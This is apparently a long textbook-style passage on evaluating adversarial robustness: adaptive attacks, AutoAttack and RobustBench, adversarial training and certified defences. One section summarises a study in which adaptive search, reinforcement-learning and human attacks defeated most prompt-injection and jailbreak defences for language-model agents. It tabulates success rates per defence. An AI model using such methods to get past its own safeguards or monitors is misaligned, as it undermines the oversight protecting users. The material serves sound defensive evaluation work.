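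One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is useless beyond a minute distance. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the gradient averaged over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the abrupt changes, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

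A second defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the class scores moved unusually far. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because PGD produces images that the model classifies with unnaturally high confidence, and attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that noise moves the image back across it. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector caught 17% of these inputs. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none and the classifier was wrong every time.

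None of this required new techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because the important work is finding out why the usual attack fails.

### AutoAttack

If every evaluation needs an expert, readers cannot easily compare one defence with another. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, propose a fixed minimum test called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks that need no tuning:

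- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- The same attack with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, keeps those that help and uses no gradients.

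The second attack guards against the kind of masking that defensive distillation caused, in which very large logits make the gradient vanish. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5. If a developer multiplies all logits by 100, the model makes the same decisions, but the ordinary loss no longer has a usable gradient. The attack replaces it with a loss equal to minus the gap between the first and second logits, divided by the gap between the first and third. Here that is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it.

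Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 published models that used no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One model, with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, scored 89.48% under one of the attacks and 0% under another. Each attack did much worse than the best of the others on at least one model, which is a reason to run all four.

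AutoAttack narrows the gap between a routine test and an expert one but does not close it. On a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, it cut the reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack, one of its component attacks, cut it to 20.4% alone. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy to almost zero on a similar network. AutoAttack is still a common measure. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 images and cites the 2019 checklist as the reason.

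### RobustBench and its current scores

*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fix the budget for each data set and test every submitted model themselves. They exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. AutoAttack flags its own results when they look doubtful. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a "best known" column and ranks the model by it.

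Defences have made real but slow progress on CIFAR-10. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained has a robust accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack. The best figure was 66.56% in March 2021 and 73.71% in the spring 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 table. The model that leads that copy dates from 2024, was trained using 300 million synthetic images, and has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. An ordinary network of the same general type has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

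The second-placed model shows why the "best known" column matters. AutoAttack alone gives it 75.28%, which would put it first, but an attack using BPDA reduces it to 73.10%. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench lists a model at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack, just below the leader's 42.66%. Both models add the same component to a network that someone else had made robust, and in both cases the apparent improvement disappeared.

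Tests on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, use a budget of 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for one adversarially trained network, which had 63.4% clean accuracy. That score is a historical baseline, not the current record.

The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies more than a quarter of the dataset's tiny, ten-class photographs when an attacker may make barely visible changes. This score measures robustness only to that kind of change. Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks on images with heavy artificial fog and measured between 22.0% and 38.8% accuracy, while an ordinary network reached 74.4%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, so fog is an unfavourable case, but a team whose cameras work in fog would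 need to know about this weakness.

### Language-model defences under stronger attack

Developers of defences for language models mostly went back to fixed tests. They collected known jailbreaks or planted instructions, ran them against the defended model and reported how many worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 such defences with attacks that adapt to the defence. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

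The defences fell into four groups. Some added wording to the prompt to keep the model on its task, and some trained the model on known attacks. Others put a separate detector in front of the model, or relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly did not know about. The attacks also came from four families, all of which repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them:

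- Gradient attacks estimate which change of wording would help most. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on text and used them against only one defence, where they reached 96%.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks and rewards it when they come closer to working.
- Search attacks ask a language model for variations on earlier attempts, and a second model grades each one from 1 to 10.
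- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

Several defences were tested against the search attack in AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles messages, calendars and bookings that may contain planted instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the search attack, which could use up to 800 queries per test case. Both models date from 2025.

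| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
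| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who tested only that combination could wrongly conclude that any defence worked perfectly. Under the search attack, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it on both models. But with PIGuard, Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

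Keeping a defence's design secret gave little protection. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the same actions occur. The search attack against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacking model had the full description.

People did better than the search attack. At least one contestant succeeded on each of 29 comparable combinations of defence and model, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most individual submissions failed, but the success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence. Against MELON, that rate ranged from zero to 2.4%, depending on the model. In several other challenges, contestants succeeded more often with the defence than without it, probably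 because of who took part and how hard they tried.

The results of *The Attacker Moves Second* have three limits. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker as much computing power as needed, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that fails this test might still deter someone with little money or few attempts. They also followed each defence's original test where they could, so the success rates come from different tasks and can't be used to rank the 12 defences. In the search experiments, they left out designs that fix an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the design itself would block the attack in most of the chosen cases. The results are therefore no evidence against those designs, although they suit fewer tasks.

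### Counting successes and failures

Even with good attacks, testers can combine the results wrongly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack tested. Suppose attack A causes errors on 350 of 1,000 inputs and attack B causes errors on 360. If 310 of these inputs are the same, the model misclassifies 400 inputs under at least one attack, and robust accuracy is 60%. With no overlap it would be 29%, and if B caused errors on every input that A did, it would be 64%. Testers need to record the result of every attack on every input because the overlap can't be calculated from the two totals. Averaging the accuracies under A and B, 65% and 64%, gives 64.5%, which is higher than any possible robust accuracy in this example.

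The sample of inputs also adds uncertainty. If an attack fails on 600 of 1,000 inputs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about three percentage points either way. A one-point difference between two models tested on separate samples of that size is therefore very weak evidence that one is more robust.

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts to attack a language model and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 0.0295. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after n failures in a row is about 3/n, so the tester needs about 3,000 attempts, all failures, to bring it down to 0.1%. At a rate of 3%, the outsider from the earlier example, who writes to 10,000 users of an email assistant, could reach 300 mailboxes.

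This limit applies only to more attempts of the same kind. If the fixed attack succeeded on none of the 80 AgentDojo cases used by Nasr and colleagues, the rule gives an upper limit of just under 4% on its success rate. The search attack succeeded on 75% of those cases with the same undefended model. A larger sample would have made the estimate for the fixed attack more precise, but no closer to 75%.

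An attack with a low success rate can also succeed through repetition. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). At 0.4%, the rate of successful submissions against MELON with one version of Gemini, the attacker would need about 170 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Attempts are rarely independent in practice. An average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack always works on one test case in a hundred and never on the others, so repeating it wouldn't help. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than the 63% expected from 100 independent attempts. It is therefore more useful to measure the share of test cases broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts each, letting the attacker revise the attack between attempts.

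### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

1. Find the threat model. For an image classifier, the claim needs a budget and a measure of size. For a language model or an agent, it needs the number of attempts and what the attacker can see and change.
2. Check the result without the defence. If the fixed attack already fails on the undefended model, the test cannot measure what the defence adds.
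3. Look for an attack built for this defence. The developers should explain why standard attacks struggled and what they changed in response. A long table of near-identical attacks is no substitute.
4. Check that the attacks work where they should. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing at large budgets, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones on nearly every input.
5. Ask whether more effort would have changed the result. A success rate that was still rising when the test ended is only a lower limit.
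6. Recalculate the headline figure. Count an input as safe only if it survived every attack, and turn "no successes" into an upper limit using the number of attempts.
7. Find the cost to honest users, such as lost clean accuracy, false alarms or unfinished tasks. A detector that rejects everything stops every attack.
8. See whether outsiders can repeat the test. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them, so a claim with no public code or model has probably had little independent scrutiny.

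## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with one-step attacks in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues developed the multi-step version that is now standard. Among defences without a proof of robustness, it has held up best under adaptive attack. It is slow, usually lowers clean accuracy, and protects mainly against the kind of input change used in training.

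### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as every δ with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is training. At each step, the program runs PGD on a batch of images, calculates the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the parameters, and updates the parameters. For the next batch, it runs PGD against the updated model.

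In the earlier linear model example, the worst change within a budget of 0.1 turned a class A input into (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), flipping the model's answer and raising the loss from 0.55 to 0.85. In one step of adversarial training, the program keeps the label A and updates the parameters on the altered input. With a learning rate (the factor that multiplies the gradient) of 0.5, the weights change from (2, −3, 1) to (2.11, −2.94, 1.06) and the bias from −0.7 to −0.41. The attacked input now scores +0.06, so the attack fails. Most of the increase in score comes from the higher bias, which makes every input look more like class A, and inputs from class B will lower it again in later steps.

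The update treats the attacked input as fixed, although changing the model would change the attack. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily. Because PGD can miss the true maximum, a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

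With ten attack steps, each update takes about 11 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic operations and found that adversarial training takes nine times as many as ordinary training. Each attack step takes less computation than the parameter update because it needs gradients only for the image, not for the parameters.

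Adversarial training also needs a larger network than ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD on handwritten digits, the networks gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn the task by ordinary training.

### TRADES and its trade-off term

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each:

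L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′)),

where D measures how much the model's class probabilities change between the image x and its attacked version x′. A larger β gives more weight to robustness. The second term does not use the label, so developers can also calculate it on unlabelled images.

Suppose there are two classes, and model P gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after an attack. Model Q gives it 0.8 both times. The first term is 0.11 for P and 0.22 for Q. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the second term is 0.23 for P and zero for Q. At β = 0.1, P has the lower total loss, 0.13 against 0.22. At β = 1, P's loss is 0.33 and Q's is still 0.22, so training moves towards models like Q.

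Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a budget of 0.031. As β rose from 0.1 to 1 to 5, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%, and robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% robust accuracy for the network from Mądry and colleagues under the same 20-step attack. TRADES is now a common starting point, but *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with a testing tool, notes that it can mask gradients at some settings. A team that uses it should therefore not rely on PGD alone for the final test.

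### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Most of the computation goes into the attack, so an obvious way to speed up training is to use FGSM, which takes one gradient step. Each update then needs two passes, compared with 11 for ten-step training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) made this work by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. It also described a way this training can fail, which it called catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises.

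The network seems to learn a loss that curves sharply near each image, so FGSM's single step lands somewhere harmless while PGD can still find adversarial examples. The training itself has then produced gradient masking. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that networks trained with plain FGSM ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ten-step PGD training. The paper also explains that a random start helps because it makes the average change shorter, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances.

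The collapse returns at larger budgets, and long training can also cause it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. One precaution that takes little compute is to run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when PGD accuracy drops, because the collapse doesn't show up in the FGSM accuracy that the training program already reports.

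Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training attack to a backdoor trigger the network has learned to recognise. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* appeared in November 2026.

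### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy can also decline during multi-step training, though more slowly. Developers can usually keep training an ordinary deep network long after it fits its training data without doing much harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this does not hold for adversarial training. After a certain point, robust accuracy on test images gradually falls as the network fits the attacked training images more closely. They found this effect on four image data sets, including ImageNet, and under both L∞ and L2 budgets.

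Stopping early recovered the loss and matched the gains of nearly all the improved algorithms published since the original method. A new method can therefore look better only because its developers compared their best checkpoint with the last checkpoint of a competing method.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier team set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40-step PGD after each epoch and kept the model version that did best. These checks should use 32-bit arithmetic, because *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks run in 16-bit arithmetic are significantly weaker.

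### Larger models and generated data

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust overfitting suggests that this is too few. Developers now add millions of images from diffusion models, which generate images resembling their training data. Wu and colleagues varied the ratio of generated to real images while training a vision transformer, a type of network that relates patches of an image to one another. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% with real images alone to 94.4% with nine generated images for every real one, and robust accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% to 73.8%.

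Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, but older designs also benefit from more data. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports 84.3% clean and 55.2% AutoAttack accuracy for WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network named for its depth and width, trained with TRADES. Wu and colleagues report 92.4% and 67.3% for the same design with generated data and a longer training schedule.

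Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the loss. For generated images as good as real ones, the formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The 0.48 remains however large N and D become. A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496L, so the ceiling is about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance, also near 90%, would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of 2024.

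The formula also helped choose a model, because it indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its computing budget. With the same amount of computation, a network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images, scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, about one point higher than the record holder. With a bigger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Leaving those out raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. With only three human reviewers, this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes the right answer on such tiny photographs.

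Since then, Wu and colleagues have reached 75.0% with a large transformer trained for 10,000 epochs. The same design had scored 72.2% after 2,000 epochs. Much of the work from 2026 uses smaller networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a small adversarially trained network's accuracy by five points under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

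Progress on larger photographs and more general models is harder to compare, because researchers use smaller budgets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the strongest ImageNet model at 62.1% for a budget of 4/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and tested it on data sets it had not trained on, where its average robust accuracy was 38.4% even at 1/255.

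| Work | Data and model | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 0.031 | 84.9% | 56.6% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ViT-L/2 | 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% | AutoAttack |
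| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 | 8/255 | 82.5% | 44.1% | AutoAttack |
| Best listed by Bunzel | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | AutoAttack |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | Several data sets, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 55.8% | 38.4% | Average over three attacks |

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting. We can see why by extending the earlier example of cats and dogs, in which a classifier that averaged 10,000 weakly informative numbers was almost always right until an attacker shifted each number by 0.04. Suppose we add one more number that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs in 95% of images, and the opposite in the rest. A change of 0.04 cannot flip its sign, so a classifier that uses this number alone is right 95% of the time,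 with or without an attack. To do better on clean images, a classifier must sometimes go against that number when the weak ones disagree with it, and the attacker can make them disagree. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the task itself.

Real images may not be like this. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this kind of example changes which class is actually more likely, so the altered input is not a proper adversarial example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images from different classes in standard data sets are almost always far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. On that view, classifiers fall short because of how they are trained.

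The results with generated data partly support this reply. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0% clean accuracy. The same design scored 11.7 points lower when trained with TRADES without generated images, and training with generated images cut the gap to 3.6 points. The ordinary network might also have improved with the extra images, so the true gap is probably larger than 3.6 points.

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that none matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model on its data set. At the usual L∞ budgets, the robust models' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. These averages include many old models, and about half of the comparisons use a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

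When accuracy is high, losing a few percentage points can multiply the number of errors. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 0.5% of clean images, while the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained misclassifies 6.3%, more than 12 times as many.

### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarially trained models tend to be robust only up to about the perturbation budget used in training. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 was at least as accurate at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

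An attacker can also defeat the defence by using a different measure of size. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could change a single number by 0.5, which is 16 times an L∞ limit of 8/255. A network trained under that L∞ limit had no such changes in its training. Developers often train a separate model for each measure, as Wu and colleagues did. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained CLIP models could resist single L∞-limited changes designed to work on many images, but concluded that the protection was only partial.

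Many changes to an input are not small under any norm. In the RobustBench tests, adversarially trained networks did much worse than an ordinary one in heavy fog. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained models on either blurred or noisy images. Each kind of training improved accuracy on the images it used but made almost no difference on the other kind. Neither searched for a worst case, but the result still suggests that a team should not expect protection against one family of changes to carry over to another.

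The min-max objective does not require a norm, so S can be any set of changes a program can search, such as sticker positions on a road sign or words added to a file. The bank in the earlier example could take old €600 frauds, rewrite them as the €120 payments the ring would switch to, and train on whichever versions its classifier misses.

### Cheaper defences

Lists of countermeasures often include four other defences alongside adversarial training. These appeal to developers because most either leave the classifier's training unchanged or need little extra computation.

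Input cleaning tries to remove the attacker's change before classification. One method used a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9% under an adaptive attack by Athalye and colleagues, according to a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Another method kept 55% accuracy, but it was tested only on handwritten digits and under a small L2 budget. Newer methods use diffusion models, whose random noise and long chain of computations can mask gradients, so a high score under a standard attack is weak evidence that they work.

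Detectors are meant to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In the same comparison, a detector-based defence kept 5%. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten detectors by 2017, and the noise-based detector from 2020 described earlier caught nothing once the attack accounted for it. The attacker only has to fool both the classifier and the detector, which adds one term to the loss.

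Ensembles combine the answers of several models. If all of them are ordinary networks, an attacker can add up their losses and attack them together, and adversarial examples that fool one often fool the others. Warren He and colleagues concluded in 2017 that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) points out that the ensembles that resist attack contain adversarially trained models. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined at 8/255, the one with the highest clean accuracy, 95.2%, mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one. An ensemble can therefore recover some of the clean accuracy that models lose in adversarial training, but it does not replace that training.

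Defensive distillation failed completely against the Carlini and Wagner attack described earlier.

Add-ons to adversarial training also need separate tests. *MeanSparse* (2024) suppresses small variations in a network's internal values with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the paper reports that it does not help ordinary networks. Its apparent gains on RobustBench also disappeared under an adapted attack.

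### When to use it

Adversarial training makes sense when an attacker controls the input, small changes are enough for the attack, and a program can search through the relevant changes. For example, it suits an image filter that people try to evade by slightly altering banned pictures. If a classifier fails because of bad weather or new customers, ordinary training on the relevant data takes less compute and is likely to help more.

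The choice between a robust classifier and an ordinary one also depends on the share of inputs that come from attackers. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy and, at worst, 0% under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network is better only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 0.08%, or about one input in 1,300.

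Even then, robust accuracy of 73.7% will not stop a persistent attacker. An attacker who can try four unrelated photographs has about a 70% chance that at least one will work. The engineer still needs to limit repeated attempts or have a person review the most important decisions.

The amount of computation needed depends mostly on the size of the model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* took about ten hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, to adversarially train a mid-sized CLIP model on ImageNet, and six days on four A100s to train a larger one. For training on web-scale data, *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reduced computation by starting with small images and two attack steps, then moving to larger images and up to four steps. A team with less computing power can fine-tune a published robust model, but it should measure robust accuracy again afterwards, because ordinary fine-tuning does nothing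 to preserve robustness.

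## Robustness that can be proved

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget alters a model's answer on a given input. The linear model from earlier has a certificate for its example input, because no L2 change smaller than 0.08 can flip the class. A high score against a set of attacks is weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack may succeed.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated budget. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 65.1% certified accuracy and 68.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 2/255, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. An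 adversarially trained network of the same design scored 72.4% under AutoAttack, but a verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The second network may well be more robust, since a missing certificate does not mean an adversarial example exists.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified an image as follows:

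1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random number added to each pixel value.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that answer appears.
4. From the count, calculate a lower limit p on the answer's true probability under noise, at 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return the answer and the L2 radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

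Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change to the input with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter the majority answer.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst classifier consistent with p has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, a shift δ lowers the answer's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 to 0.5. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it works for a network of any size or design.

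This certificate does not cover the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10. As calculated earlier, a change of 8/255 to every number has an L2 size of 1.74, which is outside the radius of 0.64. That radius covers L∞ changes only up to just under 3/255. A radius of 1.74 with the same noise would require p to be about 0.99975, so the noise could change the answer in only one copy out of 4,000.

More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides the object. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues measured 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a GPU of the time and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A quick vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no radius and abstained on 12% of images.

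The original classifier has to recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes later systems that first remove the noise with a diffusion model, which adds computation, and then use an ordinary classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster on ImageNet, but the diffusion systems have higher certified accuracy there.

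### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each part of a network could take. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Its score is s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.15, and a positive score means class A. The input (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.45. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, x₁ can range from 0.3 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.15 = −0.35. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't prove that every input within the budget stays in class A.

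The bound is too pessimistic because it combines two cases that cannot happen together. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.3, while the highest h₂ requires it to be 0.7. A linear-relaxation verifier avoids much of this error by writing each bound in terms of the inputs. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The function for h₂ bends at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range: h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting both gives

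s ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.3,

which is lowest at (0.3, 0.1), where it equals −0.05. The bound is much tighter but still negative.

Branch and bound finishes the proof by splitting the problem at the bend. If x₁ is at least x₂, then s = 2x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.25. Since s is positive in both cases, the network assigns class A to every input within the budget.

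A large network may have thousands of such bends. Splitting at 30 of them can produce more than a billion cases, although a good verifier rules out most without examining them one by one. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

### Training networks to be provable

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks on a loss calculated from the interval bounds. These bounds are usually loose, but a network can learn parameters that make them tight. Surprisingly, training with the more accurate linear bounds gives worse results, perhaps because the loss is harder to optimise, as Melis and colleagues report.

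Recent methods combine two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_interval.

The first term comes from adversarial training and the second from interval bounds. Melis and colleagues replaced the first with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one. As they lowered α, accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply when the interval term became too weak.

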